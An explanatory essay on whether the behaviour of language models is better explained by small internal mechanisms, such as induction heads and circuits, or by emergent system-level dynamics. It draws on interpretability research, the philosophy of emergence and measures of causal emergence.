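# Whether Emergent System Dynamics or Stable Small Mechanisms Govern the Behaviour of Learned AI Systems

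## The question and the systems it is asked about

Large language models, and the agents that developers build from them, run on huge collections of numbers that are set by training rather than written by hand. Researchers disagree about how to work out what such a system will do. Some, in a field called mechanistic interpretability, take the model apart and search for small mechanisms that do the same job wherever they occur. Others expect behaviour to depend mostly on how the parts interact and on the setting the system runs in, so that even a careful study of the individual parts will miss much of it. Both views have findings that support them.

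*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a copying mechanism that forms early in the training of language models of every size studied, provided the model has more than one layer. Its central part, called an induction head, works on repeated text. If A is followed by B and A later appears again, the head makes B more likely to come next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for instance, it raises the probability of "sat". The rule works for any A and B. Olsson and colleagues identified the heads by running models on repeated random sequences, where nothing memorised from the training data could help.

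The other finding, from Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, concerns groups of 24 agents running the same language model. At each step a program paired two agents at random and had each choose a name from a list. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they did not. The instructions did not mention any wider group. When the list contained only the letters Q and M, an agent running Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with no history of play chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Populations of these agents still settled on a single letter, more often M than Q.

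Predicting the copying requires knowledge of one part of the model. If the head is there and nothing else in the model overrides it, a repeated pattern will tend to continue. The letter is harder to predict. Ashery and colleagues traced the preference to the agents' third interaction, when agents with mirror-image histories no longer made mirror-image choices. A forecaster would therefore need to know how an agent chooses after each short history and how such histories mix across the group. How an agent chooses is still information about single agents, but testing an agent with an empty memory would not reveal it.

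### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers, described here following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96). Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Each head and MLP block takes the current vector as input, computes something, and adds the result back to the vector. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

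Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the output of one head at position i is

output at i = W · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ

where xⱼ is the vector at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j (the shares for each i add up to 1), and W is a matrix that training has fixed. W settles what the head carries over and in what form. The head computes the shares A afresh for every text, from the vectors themselves, so even a single head combines fixed weights with a pattern of attention that depends on the context. An MLP block has no such access to other positions. It transforms the vector at one position at a time, and it contains the units that people usually mean by "neurons".

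Copying takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information to each position about the token just before it. When A appears a second time, the later head can attend to the position marked "preceded by A", which holds B, and raise the probability of B. A one-layer model cannot do this because it has no later head to use the added information.

The additive design both helps and hinders the study of individual parts. Each head adds its output to the stream, so researchers can separate one head's contribution from another's. But Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below typically contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of these neurons pass their results through it.

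### Training, prompts and agents

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes pretraining as an automatic procedure that starts with random numbers, the model's weights or parameters, and gradually adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next word in a large amount of text. Programmers choose the procedure and the data, but leave the solution to training. No one designs induction heads into a model, for example. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied how these heads form in a modified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, observed that only three of those dimensions account for the head, and found that the time until it appears grows with the square of the input length. So theory can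 help explain when a small mechanism will form as well as what it does, at least in this simplified setting.

Developers then usually train the model further. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes reasoning models as ordinary language models extended by reinforcement learning and by search at the time of use. Pretraining and the later training stages all adjust the same weights in the same architecture, but towards different objectives. A mechanism that forms in pretraining may or may not survive the later stages intact.

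A prompt changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. A model given a few worked examples of a new task will often do the task, an ability researchers call in-context learning. An agent is a language model running in a loop. It receives an observation, acts by sending a message or using a tool, and receives the next observation. In the naming experiment, each agent consisted of the rules of the game, a record of its last five interactions, and the model. All 24 agents in a population shared one set of weights, so they could be told apart by their records but not by their weights.

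### Levels of description

One can describe the same system at several levels, from its smallest parts to a whole population:

- The weights. Together with the architecture and the input they fix the model's output probabilities, but a person looking at them sees billions of random-seeming numbers.
- Neurons and features. A single neuron often responds to unrelated things; Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of one that responds to pictures of cats and also of cars. Many researchers therefore prefer to work with features, directions in the model's activations that stand for a recognisable property. A model may have more features than neurons if it stores them in overlapping combinations, which the field calls superposition.
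- Circuits, small groups of parts that together cause a given behaviour. The two heads that do the copying form one.
- The whole model, which takes in text and gives out probabilities. Its average error on new text belongs here, and so does the rate at which it refuses some type of request.
- The model with its prompt, memory and tools, in a particular environment.
- Many agents together, where one can ask which name a group will settle on and how fast.

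Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the real causes need not all be at one of these levels. They draw on biology, where mechanisms contain other mechanisms. In one explanation, a biological neuron's firing is a simple step; in another, it is the thing to be explained, in terms of ion channels. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it serves causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

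Describing a system at a higher level can make its behaviour much easier to predict. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses the example of a fluid. Molecular dynamics tracks the position and momentum of every particle, while fluid dynamics predicts the flow using only a few bulk quantities, such as total mass and pressure. Replacing many low-level variables with a few higher-level ones is called coarse-graining, and rules that predict the system from those few variables form an effective theory. Whether language models have good effective theories is an open question, and much of the dispute depends on the answer.

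*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) also divides up the subject, but in a way that has little to do with size. It uses the scheme of the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry the procedure out. For a language model the problem is unusually well known, because people wrote down the training objective, and knowing it is useful for prediction.

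### What it means for a level to "govern" behaviour

Asking which level "governs" a behaviour could mean asking which level explains it, which level lets us predict it in a new setting, or at which level we can intervene to change it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) names evaluating, predicting and controlling behaviour as the aims of studying a model's internals, but one good account of the internals often does not serve all three.

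*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a model that refuses some requests. A researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations at one layer as input, and finds that it can tell refusals from compliance. The probe can then be used to predict refusals on prompts like those in the sample, but its success does not show that the layer computes the refusal, since some other concept in an earlier layer could be driving both the activations and the refusal. The researcher then overwrites the activations at that layer, and the refusal rate changes. This gives the researcher a way to change how often the model refuses, at least under the conditions of the test. It does not prove that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism, and the same intervention may not work against new jailbreaks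 (prompts that people write to get round a refusal). An accurate probe does not guarantee a way to change behaviour either. The paper cites work in which a probe was highly accurate, but pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found failed to change behaviour reliably.

An intervention can also work when the explanation behind it is wrong. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) replicates the set-up of an earlier experiment that had located truthfulness in 16 of a model's attention heads. Editing those heads changed the model's behaviour as expected if truthfulness were there, but the claim about location still failed. Researchers have tended to treat successful interventions as stronger evidence than this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), for example, treats the success of steering (adjusting activations to shift behaviour) as evidence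 for the hypothesis that inspired it. It may be some evidence, but the truthfulness case suggests that it can be very weak evidence about where a behaviour comes from.

We can sometimes predict a system's behaviour without examining its internals. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that ought to make no difference. Ku and colleagues report a test of this idea on GPT-4, a model from 2023. When it had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Someone who knew only the training objective could have predicted the direction of that gap, but would not know which components produce it or which ones to edit to remove it.

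We can't say how much a mechanism explains without specifying the behaviour to be explained. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts late tokens in a text than early ones. They had causal evidence for small models but only correlations for large ones. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, instead measured accuracy on tasks that a prompt demonstrates with ten examples, in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They switched off induction heads while sparing a different type of head that carries a compact code for the task. In models above a billion parameters, this did about as little harm as switching off heads at random. Induction heads mattered much more in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in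 Large Language Models* (2025), which used artificial token sequences. Removing them reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and badly hurt a 3-billion-parameter model, while removing the same number of other heads did little. The studies all found induction heads, but how much the heads matter depends on the task.

### Small mechanisms and stable ones

A small mechanism need not be stable. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, describe a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model. Researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron and saw a convincing pattern. When they used a different dataset, the pattern vanished, and the neuron responded most to sentences of another kind.

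Some large-scale regularities are stable. In the best-known one, described by CSET, models get better at predicting text along a smooth, predictable curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters. The curve holds across models of many sizes and can be described without mentioning any of their components. But descriptions of a whole model can also be fragile. For example, the claim that GPT-4 can count letters holds for 30 letters but not for 29.

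Size and stability therefore need separate tests. A small circuit supports the case for small mechanisms only if it keeps its role when the inputs, the task or the model change. If it breaks down under such a change, that is evidence for higher-level dynamics only if some system-level rule still holds under the same change.

### The two views

The labels "bottom-up" and "top-down" can be misleading, because both camps look inside models. They disagree about which variables to use. Hendrycks and Hiscott, who argue for working from the top down, favour methods that treat patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic unit.

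The bottom-up view holds that small internal mechanisms and their combinations best explain and predict what a system does. In this spirit, Elhage and colleagues analysed transformers with at most two layers, hoping to find simple algorithmic patterns that would carry over to larger models.

On the top-down view, system-level variables explain and predict behaviour best, because we learn too little from studying the parts one at a time. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare the task to weather forecasting, which meteorologists do without tracking every molecule in the atmosphere.

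## What it means for behaviour to be emergent

Scientists use "emergent" to describe large-scale regularities, like those in the atmosphere that make weather forecasting possible. They also use it for behaviour that nobody could have predicted from a system's parts. So someone who describes a language model's behaviour as emergent could mean that a simple theory of it exists, or that we shouldn't expect one.

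The field's slogan comes from the title of *More Is Different*, a paper by the physicist P. W. Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that the same fundamental laws control all matter, including our minds and bodies, but rejected what he called the constructionist converse, the idea that someone who knew those laws could build everything else up from them. He argued that large collections of parts differ in kind from small ones, and traced this to broken symmetry, in which a system that obeys symmetrical laws settles into an asymmetrical state. The naming game, in which agents with no initial preference between two letters still settled on one, roughly illustrates this.

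In *Emergence*, a review covering fields from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) treats novelty as the defining feature of emergence, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. McKenzie lists unpredictability among the traits people associate with emergence, but adds that nobody has established whether it is necessary or sufficient for novelty.

### Strong and weak emergence

A system's behaviour is strongly emergent if it does not follow, even in principle, from the system's parts and their interactions. It is weakly emergent if it does follow from them, but we can discover it only by simulating or observing the whole system, or by finding a new higher-level description. Philosophers agree fairly well about strong emergence, but less about weak emergence.

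Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, counts a high-level phenomenon as weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. Whether a phenomenon is weakly emergent therefore depends on the observer. Chalmers accepts this, and at one point calls emergence a psychological property.

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives a definition that does not depend on anyone's expectations. A large-scale state is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules step by step until the state appears. The external conditions are the starting state, anything that later enters from outside, and the outcomes of any chance events. If a shortcut exists, such as a formula that gives the state at any future time directly, the state is not weakly emergent, even if nobody has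 found the shortcut. A being with unlimited computing speed would still have to simulate a weakly emergent state.

In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau later added a broader category, nominal emergence, for any property that a whole can have but its parts cannot. A circle's shape qualifies because a single point has no shape. But the shape follows directly from the points all being the same distance from a centre, so Bedau calls it merely "resultant".

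### A glider, a gas and a calculator

These definitions classify some ordinary examples differently. One is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in the 1960s. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One pattern of five living cells, the glider, returns to its original shape every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally.

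Chalmers uses the glider as a clear case of weak emergence without strong emergence. Few people would expect it from the rules, but anyone can deduce it from them. By Bedau's definition, a lone glider isn't weakly emergent, because someone who has worked through four steps can tell, without running the rest, that after four million it will be a million cells further along. Bedau's example is another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, which throws off debris and gliders in all directions. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

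The temperature of a simple gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. No single molecule has a temperature, so the property is nominally emergent. But calculating an average is about as easy as recognising a circle, so Bedau's strict definition seems to exclude the gas's present temperature, even though physicists treat bulk properties like this as textbook examples of emergence. Physicists are impressed by how well a few bulk quantities predict what the gas will do next, but predictive power is not a criterion in Bedau's definition.

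Likewise, anyone who knows arithmetic can predict what a pocket calculator will display without knowing anything about its circuits. But hardly anyone would call its arithmetic emergent, because engineers built it in. Chalmers makes a similar point about programs written in COBOL, an old programming language for business. The low-level operations are simple, but all the complexity of a program's behaviour comes from the complicated way a programmer arranged them. He thinks neural networks have a better claim to emergence, since they combine simple units in simple ways.

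Surprising behaviour is weak evidence of emergence in a large trained network. The units are simple and the architecture is repetitive, but training has set billions of weights individually, and most of the interesting behaviour depends on their values. In this respect the network resembles a long conventional program, whose behaviour depends on its particular instructions, except that no programmer chose the weights or can explain them. The network's behaviour may surprise us only because we haven't worked out what the weights do.

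### Whether there is a shortcut to running the system

Strong emergence is hardly at issue for the behaviour of such a network. Anyone who has the weights can repeat the run and record every intermediate number. If the model samples its words at random from its output probabilities, the random draws count among Bedau's external conditions, as do the user's messages and the results that tools return. Given the weights and these conditions, the output can be computed step by step. Outsiders can't do this when the developer keeps the weights private, but the output still follows from the weights and conditions.

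Chalmers believes that strong emergence occurs and names one clear case, consciousness. He distinguishes emergent qualities from emergent behaviour, and consciousness is his example of a quality. One could therefore accept his view of consciousness without expecting a machine to do anything that its physical workings don't explain. Bedau is more dismissive and finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in contemporary science.

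A claim of strong emergence can also rest on the failure of a particular model. In *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, Schmickl (2022) used several models to predict large-scale properties of the Game of Life. Mean-field models, which use only grid-wide averages, did well after he fitted them to simulation data. A model built up from the cell level and another at an intermediate scale both failed badly. This result can help in choosing a forecasting method, but it doesn't establish strong emergence as Chalmers defines it, because the rules and the starting grid still determine every later state.

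The question is then whether there is any shortcut to running the system. Bedau calls systems without one "computationally irreducible", a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, meaning that no computation essentially simpler than the process itself will give the answer. There is a proof of sorts for the Game of Life. Conway showed that glider streams can act as signals and other patterns as logic gates, which is enough to build a universal computer on the grid. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program on such a computer will ever halt, so none can tell whether an arbitrary Life grid will ever settle down.

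This proof does not carry over directly to a language model that gives one answer, because producing each token takes a fixed number of steps. An agent with a growing memory and no limit on its actions comes closer to the Game of Life. Even for a single answer, though, testers can run the model on only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens. To say anything about the untested prompts, they need a regularity that holds across prompts.

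Irreducible systems can have such regularities. Bedau describes two variants of the Game of Life that change only how many living neighbours a cell needs. In one, a cell comes alive or survives only if it has exactly three, and every starting pattern soon collapses into a few still or blinking fragments. In the other, the number is two, and a chaotic "slime" of living and dead cells spreads across the grid from virtually any start. Predicting exactly which cells will be alive requires running the system, but a little experimenting is enough to learn the general law. Conway's original rules allow no such summary, since changing a single cell can change what happens across the whole grid. Even there, Bedau notes, one can estimate how often a random grid will quickly produce a glider by running many random grids.

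Bedau still counts all of this as weak emergence, because an experimental law is not a derivation from the rules. That seems right as philosophy, but a forecaster will care much more about the difference between systems with and without such a law. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain builds part of that difference into the definition. On her account, large-scale states are emergent only if we can't derive them without simulation and they are compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full listing can capture them. The second condition excludes pure noise, which would otherwise count as emergent.

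There are some shortcuts for predicting what a language model will do without running it. One can work bottom-up from a mechanism inside the model, such as the induction head, or top-down from the training objective, which is how researchers could predict GPT-4's uneven accuracy at counting letters. The bottom-up and top-down views disagree largely about which kind of shortcut will account for more of these systems' behaviour.

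### Descriptions that screen off detail

Krakauer and colleagues put the existence of a good high-level description at the centre of their account. At a minimum, they say, emergence requires a coarse-graining that shortens the description of a system and still predicts what the system will do. The coarse-grained variables must also screen off the detail beneath them. In terms of probability,

P(next macrostate | macrostate, microstate) = P(next macrostate | macrostate)

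so that someone who already knows the large-scale state gains nothing, for the purpose of predicting the next one, by learning the small-scale state as well. In practice the equality will usually be approximate.

Beyond this minimum, Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that at least some of them should hold:

- Scaling: as generic components are added, a new internal organisation appears that allows a new and simpler description.
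- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or abruptly, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation allows a new description.
- Compression: the system forms compressed internal representations and works more accurately or efficiently by using them.
- Novel bases: a small set of new elements appears inside the system, an "alphabet" in which it can encode many regularities.
- Generalisation: abilities that arose from one task serve for different tasks.

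In this list, scaling and criticality concern how scientists can describe the network, while compression and novel bases concern what the network computes with. A network could contain a tidy model of its subject and still be hard for outsiders to predict if the mechanisms that use that model are messy.

OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on records of legal moves in the board game Othello, shows how hard it is to tell whether a system meets even one condition for emergence. Researchers found an internal representation of the board, which looks like compression, but Krakauer and colleagues treat it only as a possible example. They note that a later study described the same machinery as a big "bag of heuristics", and they consider the evidence that the representation causes the network's legal moves to be weak. Without that causal link, researchers could still read the board off the network,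 but the representation would not explain its moves.

Krakauer and colleagues are more impressed by Guth and Ménard's work on image-processing networks, which was in preparation in 2025. As such networks grow, their error on new examples can fall, rise and then fall again. That curve alone is not evidence of emergence, since ordinary linear regression can produce it too. But Guth and Ménard reported that the peak in the error coincides with a shift in the statistics of the learned weights from one mathematical form to another. Krakauer and colleagues accept this as an emergent capability because the change in performance came with a measured reorganisation inside the network.

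They ask for internal evidence because of how trained systems get their abilities. In "knowledge-out" systems, many simple parts follow simple rules and produce something complex. Quartz, for instance, generates a voltage under pressure, though no one designed or selected it to do so. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, the complexity comes from a rich environment, and learning or evolution has adjusted each part separately. Emergence can still occur in these systems. Birds in a flock follow a few evolved local habits, and the flock as a whole steers round obstacles. But anyone who claims emergence in such a system must describe both the local mechanism and the global property, because training could have put in the impressive behaviour. At the extreme, a model that matched every detail of the world with a detail of its own would be very capable but contain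 no coarse-graining.

This is also why Krakauer and colleagues don't count a sudden jump in a benchmark score as emergence. An unfinished program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last control loop. Its performance then jumps because the program is complete, not because anything has emerged. They don't deny that a jump in a model's ability could accompany a real internal reorganisation, but they argue that the jump alone isn't enough to show it.

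If we accept this account, emergence makes a system easier to predict, whereas the usual worry is that "emergent" behaviour will surprise developers. Complexity alone therefore doesn't support the top-down view, which needs an effective theory of the whole system. Krakauer and colleagues quote a finding by Anthropic researchers that, even in fairly simple contexts, a faithful description of a model's mechanisms apparently requires an enormous causal graph. A system like that, with no small mechanisms and no compact theory, would support neither side.

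### Measuring causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues have tried to quantify emergence. Their measure, effective information, applies to any system that moves between a finite set of states with fixed probabilities. It is meant to capture causation, not just prediction. *A primer on causal emergence* gives the example of swimwear sales in June, which may predict air conditioner sales in July, although raising swimwear sales would not raise air conditioner sales. So they calculate effective information as if someone had set the system to each of its n states equally often and recorded which state came next.

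Write the probabilities of the next state as a table, with one row for each starting state. Call the rows r₁ to rₙ and their average r̄. The entropy H of a row measures how uncertain the outcome is: 0 bits if one outcome is certain, and log₂ k bits if k outcomes are equally likely. Effective information is the entropy of the average row minus the average entropy of the rows:

EI = H(r̄) − (1/n) Σᵢ H(rᵢ)

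H(r̄) is large when the system as a whole can reach many outcomes. Subtracting the average H(rᵢ) removes the variety due to noise. The difference measures how much knowing the starting state reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

Suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it jumps at random to one of those three, and it never leaves the fourth.

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
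|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average row is 1/4 in every column, with an entropy of 2 bits. Each of the top three rows has an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, and the last row has none, so the rows average 1.189 bits. Effective information is 2 − 1.189, or about 0.81 bits.

If we treat the first three states as a single state, "group", the system has two states and stays in whichever one it is in. Both rows have zero entropy and the average row has 1 bit, so effective information is 1 bit. By this measure the coarser description has stronger causal relationships than the full one, and Hoel calls the gain causal emergence. *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (Dewhurst, 2020) gives an eight-state version in which the system moves at random among seven of the states. The gain there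 is larger, from about 0.54 bits to 1 bit.

It is fair to be suspicious of a description that gains information by throwing detail away, and the gain does turn out to depend on how one chooses the interventions. "Equally often" means something different at each level. With four states, the imagined experimenter picks one of the first three states 75% of the time. With two, the experimenter picks the group 50% of the time. If we keep one policy for both levels, the gain vanishes:

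| How often the experimenter picks each state | EI, four states | EI, two states |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often at each level | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 1/4 for each of the four states, at both levels | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1/2 for the group and 1/2 for state 4, at both levels | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This result holds beyond the example. Merging states can only lose information, so under a single policy the coarse description can never carry more information than the fine one.

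Dewhurst points out that anyone who intervenes on a large-scale state also intervenes on the small-scale states that make it up, so no new causal process has appeared at the higher level. He thinks Hoel has found a good way to tell when a coarse description is more useful for explaining and controlling a system, but not evidence of extra causal power. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, argue that interventions on Hoel's large-scale variables are ambiguous. "Set the system to group" doesn't specify which of the three states to use. This is harmless here because all three behave alike, but when the members of a group behave differently, the result depends on which one is chosen. They also show that leaving out a variable and then coarse-graining can give a different answer from coarse-graining first.

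Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, still recommends choosing the states of each level equally often. Forcing one policy on both levels, he argues, would mean weighting a light switch and a bulb by the number of atoms in each. But he no longer wants the result to rest on that choice, and replaces effective information with a score built from two quantities:

score = determinism + specificity − 1

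Determinism is high when each state leads reliably to one outcome, and specificity is high when different states lead to different outcomes. In the version that uses entropies, the score equals effective information divided by log₂ n. In the example, grouping states raises the score from 0.41 to 1 if the experimenter picks each state equally often at each level. If the experimenter instead picks the group half the time and state 4 half the time at both levels, the score still rises, from 0.5 to 1.

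The gain survives, as Hoel claims. Both descriptions carry 1 bit under that shared policy, but the coarse one scores higher because the new formula divides by the logarithm of the number of states, and it has fewer states. In Hoel's other version, which uses plain probabilities, the gain arises mainly because "somewhere in the group" is easier to hit than "state 2". In both versions, a description scores higher when interventions on its states have reliable effects. That reliability is useful to anyone who wants to control the system, but it doesn't answer Dewhurst's doubt about extra causal power.

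The 2025 theory also no longer involves finding a single best level. It starts from the full description, merges states in stages, and measures how much each stage adds to the score. Several levels can then contribute to the same system, which fits the suggestion by Williams and colleagues that the real causes need not all be at one level.

Hoel concedes that causal emergence disappears if every small-scale state leads with certainty to its own unique successor. A trained language model's computation involves little or no noise, but a great many different internal states lead to the same next word, so a gain in specificity is still possible. It would be hard to find, because even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways and a large network has far too many possible states to list. Hoel offers approximations, but his demonstrations use systems of eight states.

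A rival measure uses only recordings of a system and needs no imagined interventions. It subtracts the information that each part carries about a large-scale variable's future from the information that the variable carries about its own future. A positive result suggests that the whole predicts itself better than the parts do. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, report that researchers have already used this measure to study how useful internal representations form in machine learning. They also identify a flaw that matters for networks. If ten parts carry the same information, the measure subtracts it ten times, so it tends to miss emergence in large systems with a lot of redundancy. Their correction adds the shared information back. They tested it on flocking, and its value for neural networks has not yet been shown. Researchers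 also apply measures of this family to groups of AI agents.

### What a claim of emergence has to specify

Most arguments about whether some behaviour "is emergent" could be shortened by writing down four things:

- The parts. These might be neurons, attention heads or whole agents. Behaviour can be emergent relative to one set of parts and obvious relative to another.
- The whole, including its setting: a model answering one prompt, say, or an agent with its tools and memory.
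- The coarse-graining: which large-scale variable the claim is about, and how to calculate it from the states of the parts.
- What fails to be predicted from what. This should include the method that failed, and whether it failed because no shortcut exists or because nobody has found one yet.

In the naming game, the parts are single agents, the whole is the population, and the large-scale variable is the share of agents choosing M. Attempts to predict that share from an agent with an empty memory fail. Stated this way, the claim is true but fairly modest, since a forecast from agents tested after a few rounds of play might still succeed.

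## What counts as a stable small-scale mechanism

Claiming that a small mechanism produces some behaviour requires as much precision as claiming that the behaviour is emergent. Researchers have to specify the mechanism's parts, how they interact, and the conditions under which those interactions persist. Philosophers developed a vocabulary for this by studying biology, and it applies fairly well to neural networks.

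*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" between a starting condition and a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, the entities include the two cells, the transmitter molecules and the receptors. The activities include releasing, diffusing and binding. Organisation matters because the cells must lie close together and the steps must happen in the right order. An explanation is incomplete if it lists the parts but leaves out what any one of them does to the next.

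"Regular" here means that the mechanism at least usually works in the same way under the same conditions. Something that runs only on one type of prompt can still be a mechanism, and its stability depends on how far conditions can change before it stops working or starts doing something else. No definition will settle every borderline case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that philosophers in this tradition have mostly avoided giving necessary and sufficient conditions. For networks, researchers have to settle borderline cases by experiment.

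### Circuits

In a neural network, the counterpart of a mechanism is a circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a model as a graph whose nodes are parts such as attention heads and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Its nodes correspond to the mechanism's entities and its edges to the organisation, while the prompt is the start and the next-token probabilities are the finish. The graph leaves out the activities, so a list of heads explains the behaviour only once someone has worked out what each head does.

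Wang and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. They gave it sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and it assigned the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They traced most of this ability to 26 heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a final group copies the remaining name to the output.

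Whether this circuit is small depends on how one counts. Its 26 heads are 18% of the model's heads, but only 1.1% if each head is counted separately at each position in the text. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP blocks out of their analysis. Removing any one block after the first did little harm, but removing all of those blocks left the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads can't do it without other parts of the model.

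### Features and superposition

Researchers also have to decide what the nodes should be. Heads and MLP blocks are easy to identify, but each may have many functions. Neurons are smaller but have the same problem, which superposition makes unavoidable. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the pigeonhole argument that if a layer has more features than neurons, each feature can't have its own neuron.

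*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows how a network can get away with this. Its small networks compress a list of feature values x into a shorter list h, then try to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W holds one direction for each feature, b is a list of constants that training sets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

In one example, three features share two dimensions, with b at zero and the features' directions 120 degrees apart. If the first feature has the value 1 and the others are 0, the rebuilt values before ReLU are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU turns the two negative values into zeros, so the recovery is perfect. If the first two features both have the value 1 and the third is 0, the values before ReLU are ½, ½ and −1, so both active features come back at half strength. The scheme therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few are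 active at a time.

Five features can share the two dimensions by forming a pentagon, but a feature with a value of 1 then leaks about 0.31 into each of its neighbours. Setting b to −0.31 removes the leak but also shrinks the feature's own value from 1 to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same tradeoff, in which the network suppresses interference but also shrinks the values it recovers. Real layers can fit far more features with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

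The toy networks arranged their features in triangles and pentagons, but the researchers thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks. Not every feature is a single direction. Bereska and Gavves describe language models that represent the days of the week as a circle and use it for calendar arithmetic.

Researchers now build circuits out of whole components, single neurons, or features extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations using a few features from a long list. The choice affects what they find. If two tasks use different features inside the same MLP block, component-level circuits for both tasks will include that block, even though the tasks may have little in common. Searching over neurons also means searching over far more parts. The five models that Li and Subramani (2026) studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*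 each have between 234 and 1,188 components, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

### How an induction head works

The induction head is a good example of a mechanism that researchers can follow from start to finish. Suppose a model has read the five tokens "blue lamp red chair blue". The earlier of the circuit's two heads, called the previous-token head, labels each position with the token before it:

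| Position | Token | Label from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | none |
| 2 | lamp | "after blue" |
| 3 | red | "after lamp" |
| 4 | chair | "after red" |
| 5 | blue | "after chair" |

The labels are vectors, and the residual stream has enough dimensions to hold both the label and the token's own vector without much interference.

The induction head makes its prediction from position 5. Like any head, it computes a score for each pair of positions,

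score(i, j) = xᵢ · M xⱼ

where M is a matrix that training has fixed, and then converts the scores into shares of attention. In an induction head, M compares the token at position i with the label at position j. "Blue" at position 5 matches the label "after blue" at position 2, so position 2 gets most of the attention. If M compared tokens with tokens instead, "blue" would match the earlier "blue" at position 1, and the head would copy the wrong word.

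A separate matrix, W, determines what a head copies. Here the head copies the token at position 2, "lamp", which raises the probability that "lamp" comes next. According to Elhage and colleagues, when the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to the first token in the text and does nothing.

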